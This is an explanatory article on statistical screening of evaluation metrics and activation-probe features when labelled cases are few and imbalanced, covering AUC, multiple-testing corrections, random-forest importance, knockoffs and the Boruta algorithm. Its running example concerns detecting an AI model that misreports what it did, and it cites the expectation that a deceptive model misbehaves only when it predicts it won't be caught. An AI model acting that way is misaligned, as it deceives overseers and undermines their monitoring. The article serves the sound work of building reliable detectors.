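# Statistical screening of evaluation metrics and probe features in small, imbalanced AI datasets

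## Choosing among many measurements with few labelled cases

Statistical screening, in the study of AI systems, means finding which of many measurements carry real information about some property of a model or its behaviour. The measurements may be benchmark scores, indices that a theory proposes, or quantities read from activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a text. People usually have to establish the property by hand, such as whether an answer was honest, and this takes effort, so researchers tend to have many measurements but few trustworthy labels. Under these conditions, some measurements will correlate with the labels by chance.

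Each column is a candidate and each row is a case. The minority class is the label with fewer cases, and it is nearly always the behaviour the researcher is looking for. The imbalance ratio is the number of majority cases divided by the number of minority cases.

Biologists faced this problem well before AI researchers did. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes studies that measured the activity of 6,000 to 60,000 genes in fewer than 100 patients to find the genes that separate cancer patients from healthy people. Much of the theory of screening comes from data like these.

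### Two kinds of table

In some AI studies each row of the dataset is a whole model. Even a few dozen rows is a lot in such a study, because each one needs a trained network and often a further round of training and testing to obtain its outcome. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used 21 models. It took four metrics of how far a multilingual model shares its internal representations across languages, and compared each with a score for how well the model applies a task learned in English to other languages. The score is a number rather than a yes-or-no label, but the shortage of rows is the same. The 21 models also come from five families whose members share much of their architecture and training data, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent models would.

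In other studies each row is a response, a prompt or a transcript. Rows are then plentiful, but few of them show the behaviour being studied. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, on as few as 1 to 10 positive examples. They used 340 negative examples in a test of honesty and 1,750 in a test of spam detection. They expect real misalignment to be about this scarce, either because training has removed most of it or because a deceptive model misbehaves only when it predicts it won't be caught. There can also be thousands of columns. One of their probes for Gemma-2-9b, a Google model, uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned dictionary that rewrites activations as a few active components. The SAE has 16,384 features, and the probe keeps the 1,024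 whose averages differ most between the classes.

In a smaller, invented example, a researcher has 40 responses from one language model. Reviewers have established that the model misreports (gives a false account of what it did) in 6 of them and does not in the other 34, so the imbalance ratio is about 5.7. For every response, the researcher also has 200 candidate measurements, including scores from automatic graders, counts of hedging words, the length of the response, and the strengths of about a hundred SAE features. The researcher wants to find out which of the 200 are related to misreporting.

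### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, the share of cases that a rule gets right, is a poor guide here. A rule that labels every response "not misreporting" is right on 34 of the 40 responses, or 85%, without using any candidate. A better rule can easily score lower. For example, one that catches 4 of the 6 misreports but raises 5 false alarms is right on 33 responses, or 82.5%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. The constant answer scores 0% on the misreports and 100% on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The second rule scores 67% and 85%, which average to 76%. The measure is coarse when one class is tiny. Here, getting one more misreport right raises it by 8 points, while getting one more ordinary response right raises it by 1.5.

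Both measures depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no", but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one misreport and one ordinary response, in which the misreport has the higher value, with ties counting as half. The example has 6 × 34 = 204 such pairs. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means no information, and a value well below 0.5 means that misreports tend to have lower values than ordinary responses. Cortes and Mohri note in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve* that the AUC is the statistic of the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney rank test.

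Cortes and Mohri proved in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* that AUC rises with accuracy on average, but when classes are uneven, accuracy can change a lot while AUC, which measures ranking quality, barely changes. In their confidence-interval paper, they ran AdaBoost, a standard classifier, on several public data sets. It had a 13% error rate and an AUC of 0.85 on a data set where the smaller class made up 37% of cases, and a 3% error rate and an AUC of 0.84 on one where the smaller class made up 10%.

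AUC can also miss a difference between two groups that have the same average but very different spreads. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two such groups 10,000 times, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3 and 1,000 cases in each group. The AUC averaged 0.50001. A candidate whose values become extreme in both directions when a model misreports would be quite useful, but a ranking by AUC would place it among the useless ones.

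### How far chance carries a useless candidate

A useless candidate has a true AUC of 0.5, but its AUC in 40 particular responses will fall some way above or below that. Cortes and Mohri quote a general formula for the variance, which depends on the number of minority cases n₁ and majority cases n₀:

Var(AUC) = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(P₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(P₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the true AUC. P₁ is the chance that two random minority cases both outrank a random majority case, and P₂ is the chance that a random minority case outranks two random majority cases. For a useless candidate A is 1/2. P₁ and P₂ are both 1/3, because the label makes no difference to the ranking and any one of three cases is equally likely to come lowest, or highest. The top line then shrinks to 1/4 + (n₁ − 1)/12 + (n₀ − 1)/12, which is (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/12, and the standard deviation is

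SD(AUC) = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]

With 6 misreports and 34 other responses, the AUC of a useless candidate has a standard deviation of √(41/2448), or about 0.13. Roughly two times in three, a single useless candidate will have an AUC between 0.37 and 0.63, which is too close to the chance value of 0.5 to look useful.

But the researcher looks at 200 candidates and notices the best. The largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 200 useless candidates has an expected AUC of 0.5 + 2.75 × 0.129, or about 0.85. The normal approximation is slightly too high for so few cases, and counting through the 3,838,380 ways of placing 6 misreports among 40 ranks gives 0.84. So even if nothing in the table relates to misreporting, it will usually contain a candidate that orders five pairs out of six correctly. Accepting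 candidates that relate to misreporting in either direction adds roughly another 0.02 to the expected AUC of the best one.

Real candidates are seldom independent, which lowers the best score expected by chance. If the 200 columns were 20 groups of ten near-copies, the best would average about 0.74. But the columns in each group would tend to score high or low together, and their agreement can look like corroboration. Adding more independent columns raises the expected best score. With 16,384 independent useless columns, as many as there are features in the Gemma dictionary, the best would average about 0.945 on the same 40 responses.

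The number of minority cases matters far more than the total number of responses. With the misreports held at 6, even an unlimited number of ordinary responses would only lower the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.12. Forty labels split 20 and 20 would lower it to 0.09, and the best of 200 useless candidates would then average about 0.75.

### Counting the errors of many tests

A p-value measures this kind of luck on a common scale, as the probability that an uninformative candidate would do at least as well as the one observed. If the researcher chose a candidate in advance and it orders 174 of the 204 pairs correctly (an AUC of 0.853), its one-sided p-value is about 0.002, which is strong evidence that it is informative. The same result is weak evidence if the candidate was the best of 200, because the chance that at least one of 200 independent uninformative candidates does as well is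 about 36%.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, one useless candidate in twenty passes. If all 200 candidates are useless, about 10 will pass, and the chance that none passes is less than one in ten thousand.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this mistake. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run a standard analysis of the time, with no correction for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had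 p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately left out the correction, and do not expect these correlations to remain significant with one.

Corrections differ in which error they limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of selecting at least one uninformative candidate. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to hold this rate at 5%. It divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 candidates. In the example, a candidate would then have to order at least 187 of the 204 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.92. Few informative measurements of a subtle behaviour reach that level, and one with a true AUC of 0.8 would usually fail.

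The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of selected candidates that are uninformative. Suppose that 10 of the 200 candidates are informative and that the 0.05 threshold catches 8 of them. It will also admit 9 or 10 of the 190 uninformative ones, so more than half of the selected candidates will be uninformative. A screen that holds the FDR at 10% keeps false selections to about a tenth of the list on average. This is reasonable for a shortlist that will be checked further, but not when a single false claim does harm. Holmström and colleagues tested four metrics against five tasks and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the FDR to 5% across the 20 tests.

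### Relevant alone and relevant given the rest

A candidate measurement can be informative in two senses. It has marginal relevance if it carries information about the label on its own, and conditional relevance if it adds information beyond all the other candidates. For example, if misreports tend to be long, word count and sentence count are both marginally relevant, but sentence count may add nothing once word count is known.

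Measurements that are useless individually can separate the classes when combined. Guyon and Elisseeff drew points in four clumps at the corners of a square and gave one label to the clumps where exactly one of the two coordinates is high, and the other label to the rest. Neither coordinate alone separates the classes at all, but the two together separate them easily. A screen that tests one measurement at a time discards both. Guyon and Elisseeff also warn against assuming that overlapping candidates are redundant. Two measurements of the same trait with independent errors each help, since averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2.

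*Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) defines these ideas precisely. For a label Y, a candidate X and the set R of all other candidates, X is strongly relevant if p(Y | X, R) differs from p(Y | R), which is the same as conditional relevance. X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but Y still depends on X given some smaller set of the others, possibly the empty set. Two different searches follow from these definitions, one for the smallest set of candidates that allows the best possible classification and the other for every strongly or weakly relevant candidate.

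Nilsson and colleagues proved that the smallest set contains only strongly relevant candidates if every combination of values can occur, which measurement noise usually ensures. Exact duplicates break this condition. If a table lists the same score as both a fraction and a percentage, neither column adds anything to the other, but a researcher who drops both loses the information.

They also describe a candidate that steadily raises the probability of the positive label from 0 to one half. It is strongly relevant, but the most accurate classifier ignores it because "no" is always at least as likely as "yes". For a rare behaviour such as misreporting, a search for the smallest set that maximises accuracy could therefore discard a measurement that raises the risk from 2% to 40%, even though it would be valuable to anyone monitoring a model.

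A small set has advantages for prediction. In a simulation with five strongly and five weakly relevant candidates and at most 100 cases, Nilsson and colleagues found that a linear classifier made more errors when it used all ten. A researcher who instead wants to know which metrics are valid should not reject a good one merely because the table contains a similar one. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026), a study of the indicators that a grant scheme uses to classify researchers, used the all-relevant search for this reason, to find out whether each indicator in the regulations had any bearing on the outcome.

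That search is much harder than the other. Nilsson and colleagues proved that, in general, determining whether a candidate is weakly relevant requires checking it against every subset of the others, and with 200 candidates there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ subsets. They offer two fast procedures that find the right answer under stronger assumptions, but only as the number of cases grows without limit, so this guarantee gives little assurance with 6 misreports. Practical methods approximate the answer using artificial candidates. Shadow features, which are shuffled copies known to be useless, provide a baseline for finding all relevant candidates. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that keep a candidate's correlations with the rest, are used to test for conditional relevance.

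### Random forests

Many screening methods use a random forest, a classifier that can pick up combinations such as the four clumps above. It combines several hundred or more decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits ("is this score above 0.3?"). Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, which is 40 draws with replacement from the 40 responses, so some responses appear more than once and others not at all. At each split the tree may use only a small random subset of the candidates, commonly about the square root of their number, or 14 out of 200. This keeps the trees from all relying on the same few candidates. The forest predicts by majority vote. The responses missing from a tree's bootstrap sample are its out-of-bag cases. Because the tree wasn't trained on them, they can be used to test it without a separate test set. Each response is out of bag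 for about 36% of the trees, so each tree has about 14 or 15 test responses. On average only two of these are misreports, and about 6% of trees have none.

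## Permutation importance and permutation tests: what they compute

A random forest can predict well without showing which candidates its accuracy depends on. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests in 2001, proposed permutation importance as a way to find out. It uses each tree's out-of-bag cases as a small test set. For one candidate, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run a tree's out-of-bag cases through the tree and record the share it gets wrong.
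2. Shuffle the candidate's values among those cases, leaving the labels and all other columns alone, and record the share again.
3. Subtract the first share from the second.
4. Do the same for every tree and average the differences.

Suppose one tree has 14 out-of-bag responses, 2 of them misreports, and classifies 12 correctly. The researcher shuffles an automatic grader's scores among the 14 responses, and the tree now classifies 11 correctly. Its error rate rises from 2/14 to 3/14, so this tree contributes 1/14, or about 0.07, to the average for the grader.

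Most trees never split on the grader's score, so they contribute exactly zero to its importance. If trees average four splits and the table has 200 candidates, a typical candidate appears in about 2% of the trees, or 10 trees in a forest of 500. The shuffling is also random, so importance values change from run to run. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds before interpreting the results.

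Uninformative candidates score close to zero on average. Some score below zero because shuffled values occasionally predict better than the real ones. There is no natural cut-off above zero. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015) note in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data* that the size of the scores depends on the number of candidates, their correlations and the settings of the forest. They also warn against keeping a fixed share of candidates, such as the top 10%, because this selects some even when none are informative.

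Breiman and Adele Cutler suggested turning the importance into a z-score, the number of standard errors it lies above zero. Konukoglu and Ganz (2014), in *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest*, explain that few researchers adopted this because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of trees, so a bigger forest can make a small positive importance look significant.

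### Gini importance and candidates with many values

Most random-forest software also reports Gini importance, which needs no shuffling. The Gini impurity of a group of cases is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of misreports. It is 0 for a group with only one label and 0.5 for an even mixture. For all 40 responses it is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.255. If a split puts 5 misreports in a group of 10 and the sixth in a group of 30, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.173. The software credits this decrease, about 0.08, to the candidate used for the split. A candidate's Gini importance is the total credited to it over the whole forest.

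A tree searches for the best cut-off on each candidate, so a candidate with more possible cut-offs has more chances to look good by luck. A yes-or-no flag has one possible cut-off, while a score with 40 distinct values has 39. The number of possible splits grows much faster for unordered categories, because a split can divide them into any two groups. Four categories allow 7 splits, and 20 categories allow 524,287.

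Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 cases with five candidates, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When all five were useless, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous candidate and those with many categories. It also failed to identify the two-category candidate when that was the only informative one, with a 30% chance of a positive label in one category and 70% in the other. Permutation importance did better, since the useless candidates' scores averaged close to zero. However, the 20-category candidate's scores varied so much that it could outscore the informative one in a single run.

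In the misreporting example, an SAE feature active in only 3 of the 40 responses has at most 3 cut-offs, while response length may have 39. A ranking by Gini importance would therefore favour length over the sparse features, even if both were useless.

Strobl and colleagues traced part of the problem to the bootstrap, because the repeated cases in a bootstrap sample exaggerate any chance association in the data. They recommend training each tree on about 63% of the cases, drawn without replacement, and using a significance test to choose the candidate to split on before looking for a cut-off. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, later devised a correction that removes the bias towards candidates with many categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original measure.

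### Shuffling the labels instead

Shuffling one candidate's values in a trained forest measures how much that forest's accuracy depends on the candidate. It doesn't show how much importance the candidate could have by chance alone. To estimate that, a researcher can shuffle the labels and train a new forest. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the candidates and the label but preserves the correlations among the candidates.

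Altmann and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Permutation importance* (2010). The researcher grows a forest on the real data and records each candidate's importance, then repeats this many times with a new forest and freshly shuffled labels. The shuffled runs give each candidate a null distribution, the range of importances it gets when nothing in the table relates to the label. Its p-value is roughly the share of those importances that are at least as large as the real one.

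The test works with any importance measure, including a biased one. If Gini importance inflates the score for response length, it also does so in the forests trained on shuffled data, so the test compares length's score with scores that are equally inflated.

One weakness is that the shuffled forests represent a table in which no candidate is informative. The real table may contain several informative candidates, and trees that split on those have fewer splits left for the useless ones, so the null distribution for a useless candidate is only approximate. Hapfelmeier and Ulm avoid this by shuffling one candidate at a time and growing a new forest after each shuffle, which preserves the other candidates' links to the label. As Janitza and colleagues point out, this takes far more computing. Hapfelmeier and Ulm used 400 forests per candidate, which would mean 80,000 forests for 200 candidates.

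Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix proposed a test that needs only two forests. It splits the cases randomly in half, grows a forest on each half, measures each candidate's permutation importance on the other half, and averages the two results. Useless candidates should then score symmetrically around zero. The test therefore uses the negative scores as the lower half of the null distribution and their mirror image as the upper half. A candidate's p-value is the share of this combined distribution above its score.

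Ordinary out-of-bag importance does not suit this test because its null distribution is skewed. Janitza and colleagues suspect the skew arises because the trees share many training cases, so a candidate that fits those cases by chance scores well repeatedly.

The fast test needs many useless candidates. It was designed for gene data, with 2,000 to 7,129 candidates per table. In a table of 200, perhaps 95 candidates would score below zero, and reflecting their scores about zero gives a null distribution of 190 points. The smallest nonzero p-value is then about 0.005, far above the 0.00025 that a Bonferroni correction requires. Any candidate that scores above all 190 points gets a p-value of exactly zero.

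### The added 1 in the p-value

A p-value of zero would mean that chance could never have produced the result, and no limited number of shuffles can establish that. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout published work in genetics. If B is the number of shuffles and k is the number that give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the correct formula is

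p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real labelling. If a candidate is useless, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 statistics. The chance that k or fewer of the shuffled statistics match or beat it is therefore (k + 1)/(B + 1).

Many researchers use k/B instead, which lets too many useless candidates through. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a candidate passes if k is 0 or 1. This happens to a useless candidate 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

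The problem is worse when there are many candidates. With 100 shuffles, a useless candidate has a 1 in 101 chance of beating every shuffle, so about two in a table of 200 useless candidates would have a p-value of zero. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero is below every threshold. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles, where about 30 genes would have p-values of zero even if none were related to the disease.

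The correct formula also determines how many shuffles a study needs. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. To reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025, a researcher needs at least 3,999 shuffles and must fit a new forest for each one. Altmann and colleagues recommended 50 to 100. In *importance pvalues*, a manual page for the ranger random-forest software, Wright says precise p-values require many more.

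Another version of Altmann's method fits a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, to each candidate's shuffled importances and calculates the p-value from the curve. This can produce very small p-values from few shuffles, but those p-values depend on the curve's shape far beyond any shuffled value. In tests by Janitza and colleagues on tables with thousands of candidates, the fitted version was too strict and missed more of the informative candidates than simple counting did.

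In a very small table, the number of possible label arrangements limits how low the p-value can go, however many shuffles are run. Three minority cases among eight can be arranged in only 56 ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/56, or about 0.018. Six among 40 can be arranged in millions of ways, so in practice only the number of shuffles limits the p-value.

### When shuffling is valid

The formula assumes that the rows are exchangeable, meaning that if no candidate is informative, every way of assigning the labels to the rows is equally likely. Suppose the 40 responses come from 10 prompts, with four responses each, and a few prompts produce nearly all the misreports. Any candidate that reflects the prompt's topic will have similar values within each group of four, and so will the labels. Shuffling scatters the misreports across prompts and almost never reproduces these clusters,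 so the null distribution is too narrow and the p-values are too small. The same problem arises when each row is a model and some models belong to the same family. For the prompts, one solution is to shuffle the labels in blocks of four, keeping each prompt's labels together.

The test's validity also depends on which shuffles are allowed. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, showed that Phipson and Smyth's proof was incomplete because it treats the shuffled tables as independent draws from the null distribution, although they all rearrange the same data. They proved that the test is still valid if the allowed shuffles form a mathematical group, meaning that leaving the data alone counts as a shuffle, every allowed shuffle can be undone by another, and any two in a row have the same effect as a single allowed shuffle.

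Some published studies break this rule by using only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new class takes half its cases from each original class, which should cancel out any real difference between the classes. The real labelling is not a balanced shuffle, so the test compares it with a set it could never belong to, and useless candidates pass too often.

A researcher can also use valid shuffles to account for the number of candidates. When ranking candidates by AUC, they can record the highest AUC in the table after each shuffle of the labels and compare the real AUCs with those maxima. Shuffling the labels leaves the columns intact, so the maxima reflect any correlations between columns, including near-copies, which lower the best AUC expected by chance. Hemerik and Goeman note that their results apply to methods of this kind, which go back to Westfall and Young.

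### Correlated candidates

Correlation between candidates can hide an informative one. Suppose word count is informative and the table contains ten nearly identical versions of it. Different tree splits use different versions, and shuffling one version disrupts only the splits that use it. Each version then gets roughly a tenth of the importance that word count would have alone, and all ten may rank below a weaker candidate that has no near-copies.

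Correlation can also give importance to a candidate that adds no information beyond the others. Sentence count may be uninformative once word count is known, but with 14 of 200 candidates available at each split, word count is available at only 7% of splits. The model often splits on sentence count instead, and shuffling sentence count then makes the predictions worse.

*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) explains the problem in terms of the hypothesis being tested. Shuffling a candidate's column breaks its links to both the label and the other columns, so the null hypothesis is that the candidate is independent of both. A high importance may therefore come from either link.

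*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a candidate's values only among cases that are similar on the other candidates. Cases are similar if they fall on the same side of the tree's cut-offs for those other candidates. For example, if a tree splits word count at 200, the method shuffles sentence counts separately among responses under 200 words and among those over 200. If sentence count adds nothing to word count, this shuffling barely affects the predictions, so the importance of sentence count falls towards zero. Conditional permutation thus comes closer than ordinary permutation to measuring conditional relevance.

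It needs more cases than the misreporting example has. Three cut-offs on other candidates can divide 14 or 15 out-of-bag responses into as many as eight groups, with fewer than two responses each on average. A response alone in its group keeps its value, so the importance can be close to zero just because almost no values could be shuffled.

Nicodemus and colleagues found in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* that ordinary permutation importance favours correlated candidates only when some candidates are informative. They argue that this extra importance can be useful in genetics, rather than an error, because a cluster of correlated markers may help to locate the gene that matters. Someone checking which of several similar metrics track misreporting likewise has little reason to remove the overlapping ones.

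### Impossible combinations of values

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to ordinary shuffling for a different reason. Shuffling one of two correlated candidates creates cases that could not exist. In their example, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses sex produces pregnant men. In the misreporting data, shuffling could produce a response with 900 words and one sentence, or one with 12 words and 40 sentences. The forest never trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are close to arbitrary, yet those predictions count fully towards the importance.

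They demonstrated this with a forest trained on 200 cases and two candidates with a correlation of 0.9, only the first of which affected the outcome. The training cases lay along a diagonal, where both values were low or both were high. Shuffling the second candidate moved many cases into the empty corners. A tree's prediction in an empty corner depends on which end of the diagonal its splits extend into that corner, so shuffling the second candidate can change the prediction a lot and make that candidate appear to matter.

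In a larger simulation, with 2,000 cases and ten candidates, two correlated candidates ranked above three others with the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a 20% larger effect. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear regression, which extends the same straight line into the empty regions. The problem therefore requires both correlated candidates and a flexible model. It was worse in small samples, where even mild correlation distorted the ranking.

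Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation, or removing the candidate and retraining the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Their remedies include a conditional version of the importance measure and a version that uses knockoffs, and they report that these reduce or eliminate the errors.

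Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact (CPI) also uses knockoffs, and it comes with a significance test. The researcher trains a model f, then replaces one candidate in held-out cases with its knockoff, which adds no information about the label. Because a good knockoff keeps the candidate's correlations, it does not create impossible combinations as a shuffled column does. For each held-out case i, the researcher computes

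Δᵢ = L(f, case i with the knockoff) − L(f, case i as it is)

where L is a loss, a penalty for a bad prediction. The CPI is the average of these differences. If the candidate adds nothing to the others, the model should do no better with the real values than with the knockoff. A one-sided paired t-test checks this by dividing the CPI by its standard error, and Watson and Wright use an exact test for small samples. The model never has to be trained again, which is the main advantage over removing candidates one at a time.

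The result depends on the quality of the knockoffs, and Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient method can generate them for every possible distribution. The test also needs held-out cases, which are hard to spare when only 6 are misreports. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) describe a related test that works with any trained model and does not need separate training and test data. For continuous candidates, it requires estimating only the average value given the other columns, rather than the full distribution.

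### Few minority cases

None of these changes deals with class imbalance. In the misreporting example, more than half of the trees have only one or two misreports out of bag, so the measured loss depends on very few responses. Growing more trees averages out the randomness of the forest, but the misreports used to test each tree still come from the same 6.

*An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) explains why the usual importance measure, which is based on error rate, does badly when classes are very uneven. A tree trained on such data predicts the majority label almost everywhere, and predicts the minority label only when several values fall into a specific pattern. Shuffling an informative candidate rarely creates that pattern in a majority case, so the tree still classifies almost all majority cases correctly. Shuffling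 can destroy the pattern in a minority case, but the tree had already misclassified most of those. The error rate therefore hardly changes, and the candidate gets a low importance score.

The error rate also gives most of its weight to the larger class, even when shuffling mainly affects the smaller one. Suppose shuffling a candidate raises the error rate by 30 percentage points among misreports and by 1 point among ordinary responses. If misreports make up 15% of the cases, the overall error rate rises by only 5.4 points.

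Their remedy is to measure the loss in AUC instead:

importance of j = average over trees of (AUC before shuffling j − AUC after shuffling j)

The average covers only trees whose out-of-bag cases include both classes, since the AUC needs at least one case from each. Each tree ranks cases by the share of minority cases among the training cases in the leaf, the final group, that a case reaches. A fall in this share from 40% to 10% can change the AUC but not the error rate, because the tree predicts "no" both times. If the trees grow until every leaf contains a single class, the shares are all 0 or 1 and the AUC equals balanced accuracy, which still counts the two classes equally.

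In a simulation with 500 cases, 5 of them in the minority class, the error-based measure separated informative from useless candidates no better than chance, while the AUC-based measure did somewhat better. When the classes were balanced, the two measures performed about equally well.

The AUC-based measure corrects the weighting but cannot make up for the shortage of cases. In a tree with 2 misreports and 12 ordinary responses out of bag, misclassifying one more misreport raises the error rate by 7 percentage points but lowers balanced accuracy by 25. The weighting makes real effects easier to see, but it also amplifies chance variation from a single response. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix also note that the trees do not change and still favour the majority class.

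The AUC-based measure has no natural cut-off either, so it too needs a test. Altmann's method and the fast two-forest test can both use this measure, but the two-forest test first divides the cases in half. With 6 misreports among 40 responses, 18% of random divisions leave one half with at most one misreport.

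## Shadow-feature tests and the Boruta algorithm

Altmann's test finds a cut-off for importance scores by shuffling the labels and training new forests. A shadow-feature test keeps the labels as they are and adds shuffled copies of the candidate features, called shadow features, to the table. Each copy has the same values as the original in a random order, so it can only look important by chance. If a candidate does not score higher than the shadow features, the test gives no evidence that it is informative.

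*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) presents Boruta, the best-known test of this kind. Boruta aims to find every relevant candidate, including those that carry overlapping information. *Boruta for those in a hurry* (Kursa, 2026) demonstrates this on a dataset of four iris flower measurements and four shuffled columns. Boruta kept the measurements and rejected the shuffled columns. Kursa then added a copy of the species label, which made the measurements redundant, and Boruta still kept all four.

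### One round

In the misreporting example, with 40 responses and 200 candidates, a round of Boruta has four steps:

1. Copy all 200 columns and shuffle the values within each copy, so that the table has 200 real candidates and 200 shadows.
2. Train a random forest on all 400 columns and calculate the permutation importance of each one as a z-score.
3. Find the highest score among the shadows.
4. Give a hit to every real candidate that scores higher.

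Boruta then discards the shadows, makes new ones and starts the next round. The z-scores depend on the number of trees, but this is not a problem here because the real candidates and the shadows are scored in the same forest and only the order of their scores matters.

In each round, a candidate gets a hit only if it scores higher than the best of the 200 shadows. A useless candidate is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it ranks first one time in 201, and 200 useless candidates together get about one hit per round. Comparing each candidate only with its own shadow would be far too lenient, because a useless candidate would score higher half the time and about 100 of the 200 would get a hit in each round.

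Kursa and Rudnicki repeat the rounds because the scores vary with the forest and the shuffle. In their example, which uses 12 candidates to predict ozone levels, the highest score that any shadow reached in a single run was above the lowest score of each of five candidates that Boruta eventually confirmed.

### From hits to a decision

After each round, Boruta tests whether each candidate's share of hits differs from one half. If hits were tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least k hits in n rounds would be

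P(at least k hits) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n. Boruta confirms a candidate that has significantly more hits than a coin would give, and rejects one that has significantly fewer. It removes rejected candidates from the table for good. Any candidate still undecided when the rounds run out is tentative.

*Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2026), the current package manual, lists default settings of a 0.01 significance level, a Bonferroni correction and at most 100 rounds. With 200 candidates, the corrected threshold is 0.01/200, or 0.00005. The chance of at least 70 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 0.000039, and the chance of at least 69 is 0.000092. After 100 rounds, a candidate therefore needs at least 70 hits to be confirmed and is rejected if it has 30 or fewer.

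The iris demonstration matches this arithmetic. With eight candidates, the threshold is 0.00125. The probability of an unbroken run of hits or misses first falls below that at round 10, when it is 1/1,024, and Boruta settled all eight candidates after exactly 10 rounds. With the copied label added as a ninth candidate, Boruta took 14 rounds, the earliest that a candidate with one exception to its run can be settled.

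Because the test runs after every round, Boruta can confirm a strong candidate before round 100. With 200 candidates, 15 hits in the first 15 rounds are enough. The required share of hits falls with more rounds, to 39 out of 50, 70 out of 100 and about 56% if a researcher allows 1,000 rounds.

Tentative results are common with few rounds. A shortened run on the ozone data left two of the 12 candidates undecided, and a longer run confirmed one and rejected the other. The package can also settle such cases quickly by comparing a candidate's median importance with the median of the best shadow, but the manual warns that this is a much weaker test.

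The 2010 version began with three easier stages that compared candidates with the fifth-best, third-best and second-best shadow, and it did not correct for the number of candidates. Later versions dropped these stages and added the Bonferroni correction.

### Every round uses the same cases

The binomial test treats the 100 rounds as independent, but they all use the same 40 responses and the same 6 misreports. Suppose hedging words are unrelated to misreporting, but 5 of the 6 misreports happen to contain many of them. Each round reshuffles the shadows and regrows the forest but leaves this chance pattern in the real column unchanged, so the count of hedging words can beat the best shadow again and again.

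The test therefore measures variation from the shuffling and the forest, but not from the choice of sample. After many rounds, a researcher knows quite precisely how a candidate compares with shuffled columns in these 40 responses, but more rounds cannot show whether a new set of 40 might give a different answer. Kursa calls Boruta a heuristic with no strict guarantees. He also notes that when candidates far outnumber cases, chance correlations can be as strong as real ones, and that searching for all relevant candidates does not separate the two.

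A simple calculation, not a published result, illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose that all 200 candidates are useless and independent of one another, and that the 40 responses fix each candidate's importance, so that only the shadows change between rounds. The highest importance among the 200 real candidates then has the same distribution as the highest among the 200 shadows. To get hits in 70% of rounds, a candidate has to lie above the 70th percentile of that distribution, which the best real candidate does in 30% of datasets. Boruta would therefore confirm at least one useless candidate in about 30% of datasets, although its settings appear to limit this to 1%.

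More rounds make it worse. As their number grows, the required share of hits falls towards one half, and the best real candidate lies above the 50th percentile in 50% of datasets. Some datasets contain several such candidates. If h is the required share of hits, a useless candidate passes when its own percentile u satisfies u²⁰⁰ > h, so the average number of false confirmations is

200 × (1 − h^(1/200)) ≈ −ln h

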